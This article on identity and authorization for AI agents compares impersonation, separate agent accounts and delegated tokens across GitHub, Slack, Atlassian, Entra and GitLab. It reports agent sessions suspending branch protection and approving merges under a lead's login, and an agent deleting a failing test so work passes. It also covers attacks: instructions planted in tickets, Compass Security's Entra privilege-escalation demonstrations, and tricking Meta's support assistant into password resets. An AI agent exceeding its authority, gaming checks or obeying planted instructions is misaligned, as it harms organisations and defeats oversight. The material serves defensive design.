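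The finding about the record doesn't depend on how common the practice is. GitHub has the same fields for every customer, so it records an approval that an agent submits through a person's login the same way at a bank as at a startup. Manji also points to another software project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October after running into the same problem. The same measurements from a large company would still be useful, because leads there are less likely to hold every permission at once.

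### Was it only a shared password?

The lead shared a login that could approve, merge and rewrite the rules. A skeptical reader could object that the study isn't about agents, since a human assistant or a badly written script with the same login could have done everything the sessions did. Manji accepts most of this. He writes that agents created no new kind of control failure, and that an account with all three powers would be a weakness in any company. In his view, the agents changed how often the team ran into these weaknesses, and a session was acting each time.

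The reply is right about the protection changes. GitHub's fine-grained tokens have a separate permission for repository administration, so the lead could have given his sessions a token without it. The sessions could not then have used that token to suspend the rule, whatever their instructions. Ordinary good practice would have prevented the most alarming part of the story without a new kind of identity.

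Even with the narrowest token that still let it do its job, the agent could have gone on approving colleagues' work in the lead's name. On GitHub, as Manji notes, the permission that allows software to open pull requests also allows it to submit reviews. A rule that counts only approvals from accounts that no agent can use would stop those approvals from counting, but it requires agents and people to have different accounts.

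The comparison with a human assistant also makes the arrangement look better than it is. If a manager lends an assistant his login, an investigator can later ask the assistant what the manager told her and whether he read the file. An agent session leaves a transcript, but at Bashi AI it was stored on one person's laptop and disappeared after a month. Lending a password is also a deliberate choice, usually against company policy, whereas a local coding agent shares the person's login by default. Calling the practice ordinary credential sharing is a weak defense, because security teams have spent years trying to get rid of shared credentials on the grounds that they hide who acted.

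Impersonation can still be acceptable for some tasks. If Dana sits with the agent, gives it a token only for repository A and reads each change before it leaves her laptop, a record that attributes the agent's work to her is close to accurate. The record becomes less accurate as she runs more sessions at once, leaves them working overnight or lets them review other people's code. Sharing an account also makes the agent awkward to stop, because an administrator who suspends the account to halt a runaway session locks Dana out too.

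Manji's agents were still using his identity three days after the study's cutoff. He plans to give them an identity of their own before the auditor tests the company's controls.

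## Agents with accounts of their own

Manji plans to fix this by giving agents an identity that no person uses. The platform then checks the agent's permissions instead of the person's and puts the agent's name on whatever the agent does. An administrator decides what the account can reach, usually before anyone has given the agent a task. At Dana's company, the administrator has chosen repositories A and C.

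Platforms build these accounts differently, which affects how tightly a company can limit an agent and how much a thief gains from one stolen credential.

### GitHub Apps

On GitHub, software usually gets its own identity as a GitHub App. A developer registers the app and lists the permissions it needs. An organization owner then installs it and chooses which repositories it can access. GitHub explains that an app that only needs to read code can request read access only, whereas an OAuth app would need the broad "repo" scope.

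A GitHub App can act for a particular user, but it can also act independently with an installation access token. GitHub documents how the software gets one:

1. The software signs a short statement with the app's private key, which proves that it is the app.
2. It finds the identifier of the installation, which in Dana's case refers to the app as her company installed it.
3. It asks GitHub for a token for that installation. The request can name particular repositories (up to 500) and particular permissions, but it can't exceed what the company granted.
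4. GitHub returns a token that expires after one hour.

If the request names no repositories, the token works for all of them, so the agent gets access to both A and C. When Dana reports a bug in A, a careful operator would request a token for A alone. Then an instruction hidden in a ticket couldn't make the agent use that token to change C. But GitHub has no information about what Dana asked for, so it can't check whether the operator requested more access than the task needs.

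### Slack and Atlassian

On Slack, an app can act under its own name or a person's, depending on the token it uses. According to *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026), a message sent with a bot token appears under the app's name, and the app receives events from the channels the bot has joined. With a user token, Slack treats the action as the person's own, shows that person's name, and lets the app see every channel the person can see. Either type of token can carry permission to post messages, so the agent's message about Dana's bug fix could appear under either name, and her colleagues could not choose which. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most features.

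Slack's *Tokens* also describes a token for automated workflows, which lasts 15 minutes at most. The token belongs to a bot and can let the bot see a private channel it hasn't joined. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility". It works only if the person who started the workflow is in the channel, and if the workflow began there or somebody selected the channel in the workflow's form. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, an ordinary access token never expires unless the developer turns on rotation, which replaces it every 12 hours.

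Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, where teams write shared documents. Atlassian's *Understand service accounts* describes accounts that have no password and aren't associated with a person. An administrator names the account, gives it roles in Jira or Confluence and creates its credentials. According to *Manage API tokens for service accounts*, the account's API tokens last a year by default, which is also the maximum, but an administrator can choose a period as short as one day.

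Atlassian's Rovo agents have tended to work under the user's name. When a user asks Rovo to update a Jira issue, the history shows the change as the user's own, according to a request for a separate Rovo identity in Atlassian's issue tracker. In May 2026 the company announced Agent Accounts, which give a Rovo agent a limited identity that administrators manage, according to a post on Atlassian Community.

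### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft 365 customers keep their accounts in a directory called Entra ID. Microsoft advises against giving agents either of Entra's older kinds of account, the user account and the service principal. Security policies written for people don't apply correctly to an agent with an ordinary user account, and routine access reviews may remove its access by mistake. Entra doesn't require anyone to be answerable for a service principal, which is its usual account for software. Microsoft therefore created a separate system for agents, Entra Agent ID, which divides an agent's account into several objects.

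The first is the blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. Microsoft's example is a "Sales Assistant Agent" that several sales teams deploy, including one for North America and one that sells to startups. The blueprint holds the credentials, such as a certificate or a secret string, and creates an agent identity for each team's agent. An agent identity has its own identifier, display name and permissions, but no credentials. An administrator can grant a permission to one agent identity, or grant it at the blueprint level and let all the blueprint's identities inherit it.

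When the startup team's agent needs to read a document, the process is:

1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra.
2. Entra returns an exchange token for the startup team's agent identity.
3. The software uses the exchange token to prove that identity and asks for access to the document service.
4. Entra issues an access token that carries the agent identity's permissions, and the service checks them before it provides the document.

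Agents can also act for a signed-in person through a different exchange.

Agent identities are a type of service principal, and Microsoft notes that service principals can't have a mailbox, join a Teams chat or appear in the organization chart. A company can give an agent these abilities by creating a user account for it. Microsoft links each such account to exactly one agent identity and recommends creating an account only when the agent has to act as a user. The account has no password. Microsoft says the blueprint gets access by impersonating the agent identity, which then impersonates the user account.

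The blueprint lets administrators manage every agent of one kind together. If the sales agent starts misbehaving everywhere, they can disable its blueprint, which according to Microsoft prevents all its identities from authenticating.

### If someone steals a blueprint's credential

In June 2026, the security firm Compass Security pointed out in an analysis of Entra Agent ID that the blueprint holds the credentials for all its agents. Anyone who steals one of these credentials can obtain tokens for any of the blueprint's agent identities. Suppose the North America agent can read a few documents and the startup agent can edit customer contracts. Their separate permissions limit the damage if an attacker tricks the North America agent with a planted instruction, but an attacker who steals a blueprint credential can also act as the startup agent and edit the contracts.

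An attacker may be able to create a new secret instead of stealing an existing one. In Compass's first demonstration, the attacker had taken over the account of a blueprint's owner, the person who administers it. Owners can add credentials, so the attacker added a secret and used it to authenticate as one of the blueprint's agents. That agent had permission to assign directory roles. Entra doesn't allow an agent to be a Global Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant, but the attacker used the agent to give that role to the owner's account.

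The second demonstration started from a blueprint in the attacker's own tenant. Vendors can offer blueprints to other organizations, whose administrators accept them by consenting to a list of permissions. The attacker sent an administrator a consent link. After the administrator accepted, the attacker still held the blueprint's credential and could use it to create agents in the victim's tenant, as any blueprint can. These agents inherited the permissions the administrator had approved, including one that let the attacker add credentials to the victim's other applications. Entra requires a human sponsor for each agent, but the attacker only had to enter the name of a valid user.

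Microsoft Entra blocks some dangerous permissions for agents. When Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services, Entra blocked 97 and allowed the rest. Agents need many ordinary permissions, but Compass classed six of the allowed ones as dangerous, and some had much the same effect as blocked ones. Inherited permissions also don't appear on the agent identity, so an administrator has to examine the blueprint to find them.

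These attacks need a powerful agent as well as a stolen credential, since a thief who took over an agent that can only read calendars could do nothing more than read them. Compass also notes that service principals have long had a similar weakness with owners. In its tests, two existing administrator roles for applications couldn't control the new agent objects. The research took about two weeks, covered a product that was changing quickly, and left out Conditional Access, Entra's rules about when an account may sign in. Companies could reduce the risk by protecting anyone who can change a blueprint's credentials as closely as they protect a senior administrator, as Compass advises.

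GitHub Apps have a comparable weak point. Installation tokens expire after an hour, which makes a stolen one less useful, but a thief with the app's private key can keep requesting new ones. The key works for every customer's installations of the app, within the permissions each customer granted.

### The case for a separate account

Even with that risk, a separate account fixes much of what went wrong at Bashi AI. When the agent has its own name, a colleague who opens the pull request can see that Dana didn't write it and review it accordingly. Glean's *Agent identity* says that when an agent has no account of its own, its fixes appear under the names of people who never read them. Glean has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the alternative, but Manji's records contain the same problem.

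The company can also limit the account's permissions to what the job requires. Unlike Dana's account, the agent's has no access to repository B, so a planted instruction can't make the agent change that repository. An administrator can also withhold from the agent powers that the person has. Manji's sessions could suspend the branch protection rules because he could, but an agent that only opens pull requests doesn't need administrator rights.

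An agent may keep working when nobody is there, such as by watching a test system overnight or spending several days updating old code, so its access shouldn't depend on one employee. Ussery warns that a Slack app built entirely on user tokens breaks when the company deactivates the user they belong to. A GitHub App stays installed after the person who installed it leaves, and it doesn't take up a paid seat.

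Giving the agent its own account also suits a channel where several people instruct it, since no one person's account would be right for all of them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that its agents in Slack generally rely on shared connections to other applications because Slack can't pause a run while each person who calls the agent signs in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends using a service account for these connections. If the person who built the agent connects a personal account instead, colleagues who use the agent may gain access to that person's data.

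### How Dana can get at repository C

Dana doesn't have access to C, so GitHub won't let her open it. But if she asks the agent how the code in C handles failed payments, the agent can read C under its own account and tell her. She could also ask it to change the code. GitHub checks the agent's permissions and allows the request.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which software with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write statistics to its own directory, which held the company's billing records. When a user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place for debugging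 information, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to pass the compiler a capability for that file, and a user without a capability for the billing records could not pass one.

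An agent with its own account is harder to protect than the compiler. The operating system at Tymshare could have checked the user's rights, but when Dana's agent uses its own token, GitHub receives nothing that identifies her, so it can check only the agent's permissions. The user at Tymshare also had to know the exact name of the billing file, whereas Dana can ask a vague question and let the agent find the file for her.

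Even without intending harm, she might ask the agent to look at how other teams have solved a similar problem, and the agent might copy a passage from C into a pull request in A, where many more people can read it. An outsider who plants instructions in a ticket can exploit the same gap. SANS, a security training organization, argues that AI agents are especially exposed because natural-language instructions can steer them. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers defaced Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's, in May 2026 after instructions circulated for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords.

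Sometimes the access is deliberate. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* gives the example of BudgetBot, an agent that a finance team creates on Notion's shared-document platform. The team gives BudgetBot access to private budget pages and lets the heads of other departments use it. The department heads can't open the pages themselves, but they can ask BudgetBot about anything on them and even get the full text. Notion says this is intended, and it is a sensible way to answer budget questions without sharing every document. But if the finance team later removes somebody from a private page, that person may still be able to get its contents through BudgetBot. And if BudgetBot can edit the page, the person can tell it to make changes.

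Notion's *Custom Agents security features* describes several safeguards that Notion has added. People who share an agent see a warning about the private material it can reach, and must confirm. The agent appears in the sharing menu of each page it can access, and anyone with full access to the page can remove it there. These measures help an owner make an informed decision about who may use the agent, but they don't check each question against the asker's permissions, so the owner has to predict what everyone might request.

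Users can't always tell whether an agent is using their permissions or broader ones. According to Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance*, a Rovo agent acts for the person using it and can return only information that person is allowed to see. But Atlassian's bug report *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* describes an agent that respected page restrictions in chat but not when a user started it through an automation. The report suggests that the automated search likely ran under a service account with broader permissions.

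Dana's company could keep a separate account for the agent and still prevent it from exposing C to her. It could let only people who already have access to C use the agent, but that would exclude Dana. It could create two agents, one for A and one for C. Or the agent's software could request a GitHub token for a single repository each time. Like Hardy's capabilities, the token would cover only the place where the work should happen. The software would still have to check that Dana may use that repository, because otherwise she could ask for a task in C. Instructing the agent not to reveal C is the weakest option, since another instruction might override that one.

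### Too many accounts, or too few

Creating a separate agent for each set of permissions protects C, but it gives the company more accounts to manage. An agent that keeps working after Dana leaves can also keep working after everyone has forgotten why it exists, with credentials that are still valid and output that nobody reads. The optional description field on an Atlassian service account is a suggested place to name the person or app that uses it, so an administrator who leaves it blank may struggle to work out who or what uses the account a year later.

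Platforms can require that somebody remain in charge of each agent. Notion stops an agent if it has had no owner for seven days or if it uses a resource that none of its editors can still access. The seven-day rule could interrupt work that the company needs, but somebody would then at least notice that the agent has no owner. Microsoft uses sponsors for the same purpose, although Compass's attacker showed that a name in the sponsor field doesn't prove that the person agreed to sponsor the agent.

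Companies can also create too few accounts. Atlassian includes five service accounts for free, and its paid tiers allow up to 250 or 1,000. A team with five accounts and eight agents may well have some agents share an account. Glean's *Set up Atlassian service credential* explains how to connect agents to Atlassian with a single service account's key, which gives them "a shared, non-human identity". A shared account needs every permission that any of its agents needs, so an agent that only summarizes tickets may also be able to delete them. Colleagues can no longer tell from the account name which agent acted, and an administrator who suspends the account stops all of its agents.

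Sharing an account does less harm when several copies of one agent do the same job for the same people, provided the record identifies each session. A new account is worth creating when an agent needs different permissions or when different people are allowed to give it instructions. Entra makes the extra accounts easier to manage by letting administrators set rules for all agents created from the same blueprint, but one stolen credential can then put all of those agents at risk.

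### Accounts that look like colleagues

An agent with a mailbox and a place in the organization chart can look much like a person. In a November 2025 notice to customers, Microsoft (2025) described such agents as "virtual colleagues" that attend meetings, exchange emails and chats, and learn from their interactions. People who work with one for months may come to check its messages less carefully than they would check other software's output, or tell it things they would tell only a colleague. They might also treat "looks fine to me" from the agent as a person's considered opinion. How often this happens is unknown, but the design makes it easy to mistake the agent for a person.

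A clear label helps people recognize an agent's account. Microsoft marks these accounts as agents in the directory, and GitLab labels service accounts in its membership lists. But someone who receives a forwarded email or a screenshot of a chat may see only the display name, which an administrator can change. The name should therefore make clear that the account belongs to an agent. "Sales Assistant Agent" does this, but a human first name and a portrait would not.

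Software can make a similar mistake. The security company Semperis found that Microsoft built the agent's user account on the data type for human users without adding any properties. Any part of Microsoft's system that handles users therefore has to recognize agents and apply the extra restrictions itself. Microsoft's documentation rules out privileged administrator roles for these accounts, but in tests Semperis assigned them three of the 32 roles that Entra marks as privileged. One was AI Administrator, which, according to Compass, can add credentials to blueprints. If both results still hold, a company could give an agent a role that lets it take over other agents.

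## Delegated authority: naming both the person and the agent

Suppose Dana asks an agent to fix a bug. If the agent uses her account, it can also change repository B, which is unrelated to the bug. If it has its own account, it can change repository C, which Dana can't access herself. The platform can prevent both problems if every request names both Dana and the agent, and the platform checks the permissions of each.

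This arrangement is delegation, in which the agent acts openly as Dana's representative instead of impersonating her. In their standard on token exchange, Jones and colleagues mention the name "composite token" for a token that describes more than one party. Decoded, the token for Dana's bug fix might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-host",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "scope": "code:write",
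  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The company's login service ("iss", the issuer) created the token for the code host ("aud", the audience). The token lets the agent write code until the time in "exp", given in seconds since the start of 1970. The subject, "sub", is Dana, whose rights the agent is using, and the actor, "act", is the agent. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't replace Dana's name with a more powerful colleague's. Without the "act" line, the token would still work, but it would identify only Dana to the code host.

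### How an agent gets a token for two

Token exchange is the standard way to get one:

1. The agent's software sends the issuer a token for Dana (the subject token) and a token for itself (the actor token). It can also specify the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
2. The issuer checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can settle this in advance with a claim called "may_act", which names a party that is allowed to act for her.
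3. The issuer returns a new token, which can be narrower and shorter-lived than Dana's. In one of the standard's examples it lasts a minute.
4. The agent presents the new token to the code host.

The actor token is optional, however. Jones and colleagues point out that a request with only a subject token can't produce delegation, so the result is impersonation. Even when the software sends both tokens, the issuer decides whether to name both parties in the new one. A product that offers access "on behalf of" a user may therefore give the code host a token that names only Dana. A company can check by sending a test request and looking at what the code host records.

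A system can instead identify the agent but omit the person. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, when a company publishes certain agents to Teams or Microsoft 365, the tools those agents call receive only the agent's identity, not the user's token.

Microsoft Entra has its own on-behalf-of flow, which Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes. It uses the blueprint, Entra's template for one kind of agent:

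1. Dana signs in to an application, which receives a token for her, addressed to the agent's blueprint.
2. The application passes her token to the blueprint's software.
3. The software presents the blueprint's own credential, and Entra returns an exchange token for one particular agent identity.
4. The agent identity sends Entra both tokens. Entra checks that Dana's token names this blueprint as its audience and that the agent identity belongs to the blueprint.
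5. Entra issues a token for the service the agent wants to use.

An administrator approves the permissions on the blueprint, because agent identities can't show Dana a consent page. Dana's only part in the delegation is to sign in and use the application.

The final token identifies both parties, but in Microsoft's own way. Microsoft puts the user in a claim called "oid" and the agent in "appid" or "azp", and uses the number 11 in another claim to mark the actor as an agent. Its list of claims doesn't include "act", so a service that looks for the agent there would miss it. A service that reads only the user's identifier would treat the request as Dana's own.

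The identity company Auth0 does use "act". Auth0's *Agent Identity in Tokens* adds labels that mark each party as a user, an AI agent or another kind of software, but each receiving service must opt in. The labels come from *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal by McGuinness (2026), who found that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent the actor, so companies use private conventions.

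### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab builds delegation into its code-hosting platform. According to GitLab's customer guide *Composite identity*, an agent's service account has the Developer role in each project where somebody enables the agent. When a user starts the agent, GitLab creates a token for that run.

According to GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity*, the token belongs to the service account, but its scopes include Dana's user number, in the form "user:123". A service account can't sign in through a browser, so GitLab's own features create the token directly, without a consent page. One setting on the service account and one on the OAuth application have to be in place first. Neither appears in GitLab's forms, so a service account that an administrator creates by hand has no composite identity until somebody sets it up in code.

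GitLab then checks, on every request, that both the service account and the person whose number is in the token have access to the resource. If either doesn't, GitLab refuses the request. Inside the application, GitLab treats Dana as the current user, so permission checks that its developers wrote for people still apply to her. Separate rules determine whose name appears on the resulting work.

When the person and the agent have different roles in a project, the more restrictive role applies. If Dana is a Maintainer and the agent has the less powerful Developer role, the agent works as a Developer. If she uses a single command to ask two AI reviewers to look at a change, GitLab checks that each reviewer's account has access to it. But a request can act as only one service account, and GitLab raises an error if there is an attempt to add a second.

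GitLab also restricts the composite token to two scopes meant for AI work. But a run can start automated jobs, which use a different kind of token with different restrictions, so reviewing the composite token shows an administrator only part of what the run can do.

GitLab recommends composite identity for anything an AI writes on the platform, but it doesn't apply to GitLab's own agentic chat or to scheduled automations.

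### What the agent may do

The general rule is:

allowed = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ token scope

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, meaning whatever the sets have in common. For Dana's bug fix, with a token that permits writing code, the rule gives this result:

| Repository | Can Dana change it? | Can the agent change it? | Does the token permit writing code? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
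| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent can therefore access only A. An instruction hidden in a ticket can't make the agent change B, and Dana can't use the agent to reach C, which removes the confused deputy problem for this request. If somebody removes Dana from A at noon, GitLab refuses the agent's next request to A, even though the service account still belongs to the project.

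The rule doesn't limit the agent to the task, though. Suppose Dana and the agent can also both change a fourth repository, D. Her bug is in A, but the rule lets the agent change D as well. GitLab confirms that an agent can reach every project it shares with the user, even one where the user has never used it. To keep the agent out of D, the token's scope would have to be limited to A.

Tokens that cover several services make this worse. Jones and colleagues explain that a client requesting several scopes at several services is requesting every scope at every service. If the agent needs to write code on one service and only read messages on another, it should get two tokens, because with a single token it could also write messages.

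A token that names two parties also doesn't guarantee that a service will check both. The token exchange standard defines how to request a token and name the actor, but it leaves access decisions to each service. A service could apply Dana's permissions and use the agent's name only in its log. That would improve the record, but the agent could still change B. GitLab's documentation is valuable because it specifies the checks as well as the token.

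### The case for delegation

South and colleagues argued for naming both the person and the agent in 2025, with a design that uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary token that identifies the person. The second describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limits. In the third, the delegation token, the person authorizes the agent to act for her. She signs this token, and it refers to the other two, so a service can confirm that she authorized this particular agent. It contains an expiry time or other conditions and can include a short statement of the goal.

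One of their examples shows why a service might want to know it is dealing with an agent. A physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it the whole patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a standard caveat that everyone overlooks. If the portal had had information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

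They also distinguish two ways of limiting an agent. Task scoping specifies what it may do, such as drafting a financial report, and resource scoping specifies which files, tools or data it may use. They would rely mainly on resource scoping, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources exactly, even when somebody has tricked the model. Since few people want to write such lists, a language model would translate a plain request into formal rules, and the person would check them before they took effect. That check is the weak point, because an attacker might manipulate the translation and a tired reader might miss an error in a long policy.

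South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation similarly argued that explicit delegation should replace impersonation, with tokens that identify the agent separately from the person. It found that OAuth already works well when an agent uses several tools inside one company while the user is present. The unsolved cases were agents that work for days, serve several people, start other agents or cross into other organizations.

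Both papers rely on design arguments and examples, so they don't show how much harm delegation would prevent in practice. Manji's study of Bashi AI gives some idea of this. With composite tokens, GitHub could have shown that agents submitted the approvals behind 71 merges, and an auditor would have known to ask about them. The tokens still wouldn't have shown whether the technical lead had decided to approve each change.

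### Standards, drafts and products

Most proposals for delegation are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. An individual can submit a draft, and an IETF working group may later adopt it. Adoption is a sign of wider interest, but the draft is not yet a standard.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft that has expired, proposed a consent page that names the agent. The application would identify the agent requesting access, Dana would approve that agent, and the agent would then prove its identity before the application received a token. WorkOS, which sells login software, argues that the market lacks this kind of flow because Microsoft's version works well but only among Microsoft's products.

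Another proposal gives the decision to the company. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, start from the login service that many companies already use for all their applications. Suppose the agent's application needs to post in the team's chat:

1. Dana signs in to the application through the company's login service, which gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
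2. The application returns this statement to the login service and asks for access to the chat service on her behalf.
3. If company policy allows it, the login service issues a signed grant that names Dana, the application and the chat service.
4. The chat service checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token.

Dana doesn't have to consent separately to each connection, and the company can see and control all of them. However, the grant identifies the application, not necessarily the agent. The application may send an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later extensions to define how that token is handled. They warn that an application could pair a valid token for a person with an unrelated agent's token and so overstate what the agent may do.

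Transaction tokens address what happens after a request arrives. A large platform passes each request through many internal services, and any of them could drop the record of who made it. GitLab's background jobs, for example, can carry only one identity, so its developers must attach the right service account just before the work starts. A transaction token would preserve the original request's context through every internal call.

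With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent usually reaches a collaboration platform through an intermediate server. South observed in 2025 that MCP's authorization covers only the connection from the agent to that server. The server then needs its own access to GitHub, which developers often arranged with custom code, so GitHub might receive neither the agent's identity nor Dana's. Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP's current version, released in July 2026, hardened authorization. Descope, another login company, found that authorization was mostly unchanged, with some additions.

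One addition is the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which lets a company's login service decide who can use which Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The MCP blog has declared it stable. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's post on rohitraj.tech, reports that the extension relies on the identity assertion grant. If so, companies are already using a feature that depends on an unfinished draft.

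| Proposal or product | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange and the "act" claim | Adopted internet standard |
| Consent to a named agent | Individual draft, expired in February 2026 |
| Identity assertion grant | Working-group draft, not yet a standard in October 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft as of June 2026 |
| Consistent rules for naming the actor | Individual draft from April 2026; Auth0 offers a version in early access |
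| MCP authorization | Shipped in the July 2026 specification |
| MCP's enterprise extension | Stable |
| Entra's on-behalf-of flow | Shipped, specific to Microsoft |
| GitLab's composite identity | Shipped, specific to GitLab |

A platform that wants to name both the person and the agent today can use an adopted standard for the token, but it has to write its own rules for nearly everything else, including what to check and how to label an agent.

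### A scheduled run that nobody asked for

Suppose the agent checks A for outdated software libraries every night. No person requests the check, so the rule has no person's permissions to include. GitLab runs scheduled automations under a dedicated service account, and only that account's role limits them. Microsoft likewise has a separate flow for agents that act without a user.

For a scheduled run, it is more accurate to record that there was no requester, and to name the account's sponsor separately, than to name whoever created the schedule. If Dana set up the schedule in March, she may know nothing about what the agent does in November, and the job would break or keep using her name after she left. The account the agent uses for these runs should have very narrow permissions, since no second check will catch a mistake.

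Schedules also create a loophole. Dana can't reach C through an ordinary request, but she could schedule a job that runs entirely on the agent's permissions, which include C. So the platform should check the creator's access when she sets up or edits a schedule, even though the job won't use her permissions when it runs.

An overnight task that Dana started is different because she asked for it. Her access token may expire before the work is done. Entra lets the agent renew it, but Auth0 doesn't support renewal for its on-behalf-of exchange. If the agent reaches a step that needs fresh approval, South suggests using a standard under which Dana gets a request on her phone or another device while the agent continues with other work.

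### Three people in one channel

The agent could also be in a channel with Dana, Omar and Mei. Omar can use only A, while Mei can use A and C. Mei asks for a summary of C. She and the agent both have access, so the rule allows it. The agent then posts the summary in the channel, where Dana and Omar can read it.

South illustrates the same problem with a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared channel. The agent can see salaries because the officer can, and it might reveal them to everyone in the channel. There is no standard way to limit the agent to information that every member is allowed to see.

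Using only the permissions that everyone shares would solve this, which here would leave only A. But if the team invited a contractor with no repository access, the agent could do nothing. A more practical approach is to treat changes and answers differently. When Mei asks for a change, the platform checks both her permissions and the agent's. When the agent posts an answer, it uses only material that everyone in the channel may read, and it sends anything else to Mei privately.

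The agent's memory can defeat this. If the agent reads C for Mei and then answers Dana in the same session, details from C may appear in the answer. The operator would need to keep a separate session for each person, or limit a shared session to material that everyone in it can access.

When several people contribute to a request, it may be unclear whose name should go in the token. Dana might describe the fix, Omar add a condition, and Mei tell the agent to go ahead. The standard token has one subject, and GitLab's composite token combines a service account with one person. The platform should probably name the person whose message triggered the action, here Mei, and keep links to the other messages.

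### A subagent two steps down

Suppose the coding agent starts a testing agent, which starts a third agent to read the error logs. An "act" claim can contain another "act" claim, so the log reader's token can name Dana as the subject, the log reader as the current actor, and the two earlier agents as previous actors. Auth0 allows up to five steps.

Jones and colleagues don't let services use the earlier actors in access decisions. The code host may consider only the current actor and the main part of the token, including Dana and the scope. The coding agent has access to A and C. Suppose the testing agent has its own account, with access to A and B. Dana also has access to A and B, so if the token merely permits writing code, the testing agent can change B for her. The coding agent can therefore get B changed by asking the testing agent, even though it can't change B itself.

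Each subagent in a chain should therefore receive at most the authority its parent could use for the task, and often less. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks a weak agent can gain access by having it start one with broader permissions. This limit also lets an administrator work out the worst case from the first token alone, without predicting which subagents the agent will start. In this example, the testing agent's token should name A, because A is all the coding agent could use for Dana.

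With token exchange, the issuer is in the best position to enforce this, because it receives the parent's token along with the request for a new one and can refuse anything broader. The standard doesn't require it to refuse, but *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), an individual's draft, would use token exchange to reduce an agent's authority in this way. The code host receives only the last token. It can verify the issuer's signature but has to trust that the issuer narrowed the scope at each step.

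South describes an alternative in which the agents narrow the tokens themselves. In formats called macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can add restrictions without contacting the issuer but can't remove earlier ones. The service that receives the token can check the restrictions itself. However, no central service tracks which copies exist, so it is hard to withdraw a token that several agents have already passed along. Most companies already have a central login service, and for work inside one company it seems sensible to let that service narrow the tokens.

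### Crossing into another company

Dana's bug is in a library that a supplier maintains, and her agent needs to open a pull request in the supplier's repository. The supplier has no account for Dana and knows nothing about her agent.

Under the working-group draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026), the agent would exchange its token at its own company's authorization server for a grant that it can present to the supplier. The supplier's authorization server would check the grant and issue its own token. To continue the work at a third company, the agent would repeat the process.

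The identity assertion grant is a more specific version of this that works only if the supplier already accepts sign-ins from Dana's company. Each grant is for a single receiving server, so the agent can't reuse it with the supplier's other partners.

The supplier can verify that Dana's company vouches for her, but not what the agent was allowed to do inside the company or whether the company narrowed its authority before sending it out. The supplier therefore needs to set its own limits on the agent, as it would for a visiting contractor, which both proposals allow. The supplier should also learn no more about Dana than it needs. Parecki and colleagues advise login services to leave out additional identifiers, such as her email address, unless the receiving server needs them to find her account.

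### Consent that people click through

A common objection to delegation is that it depends on consent, and people agree to almost anything that stands between them and their work. Agents make this worse because they act quickly. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody could consider an approval prompt for each change, and anyone who tried would soon approve them without reading.

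South proposes setting limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets, and interrupting people only for unusual or risky actions. *JAG-IR* (Parecki, 2026), an early draft, lists the approval of high-risk transactions among its uses. Entra and the identity assertion grant replace most individual consent with an administrator's decision. The administrator may well read the request more carefully than Dana would, but one careless approval then affects everyone.

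Careless consent is less of a problem under the intersection rule than under ordinary OAuth. It can widen the token's scope, but not Dana's access or the agent's. Even if Dana agrees to every prompt without reading it, the agent can't use C, because she has no access to it, or B, because the agent's own account has none.

### Users who can reach everything

The rule is weaker for people with very broad rights. If the company's chief engineer owns every repository, her permissions don't restrict the agent, which can use whatever its own account and the token allow. GitLab acknowledges that, for such users, the service account's memberships set the limit.

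Those memberships can grow quickly. GitLab adds the service account for one of its built-in agents to every project where such agents are turned on. If a company turns them on everywhere, the chief engineer's agent can reach every project, and checking the engineer's own permissions does nothing to limit it. Senior engineers are also likely to give agents the most sensitive work.

Capping the agent's role still helps. If the agents at Bashi AI had held only a role like GitLab's Developer, the lead's administrator rights would not have expanded their permissions. A company should therefore set an agent's permissions as though the employee with the most access will use it, and let as few people as possible use agents with wide access.

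### Permission is not intention

The hardest objection is that a token can't show whether the person wanted a particular action. Suppose the agent can't fix Dana's bug and deletes the failing test instead. The change passes all of the code host's permission checks, because Dana and the agent may both write to A and the token permits writing code, even though Dana never wanted the test deleted.

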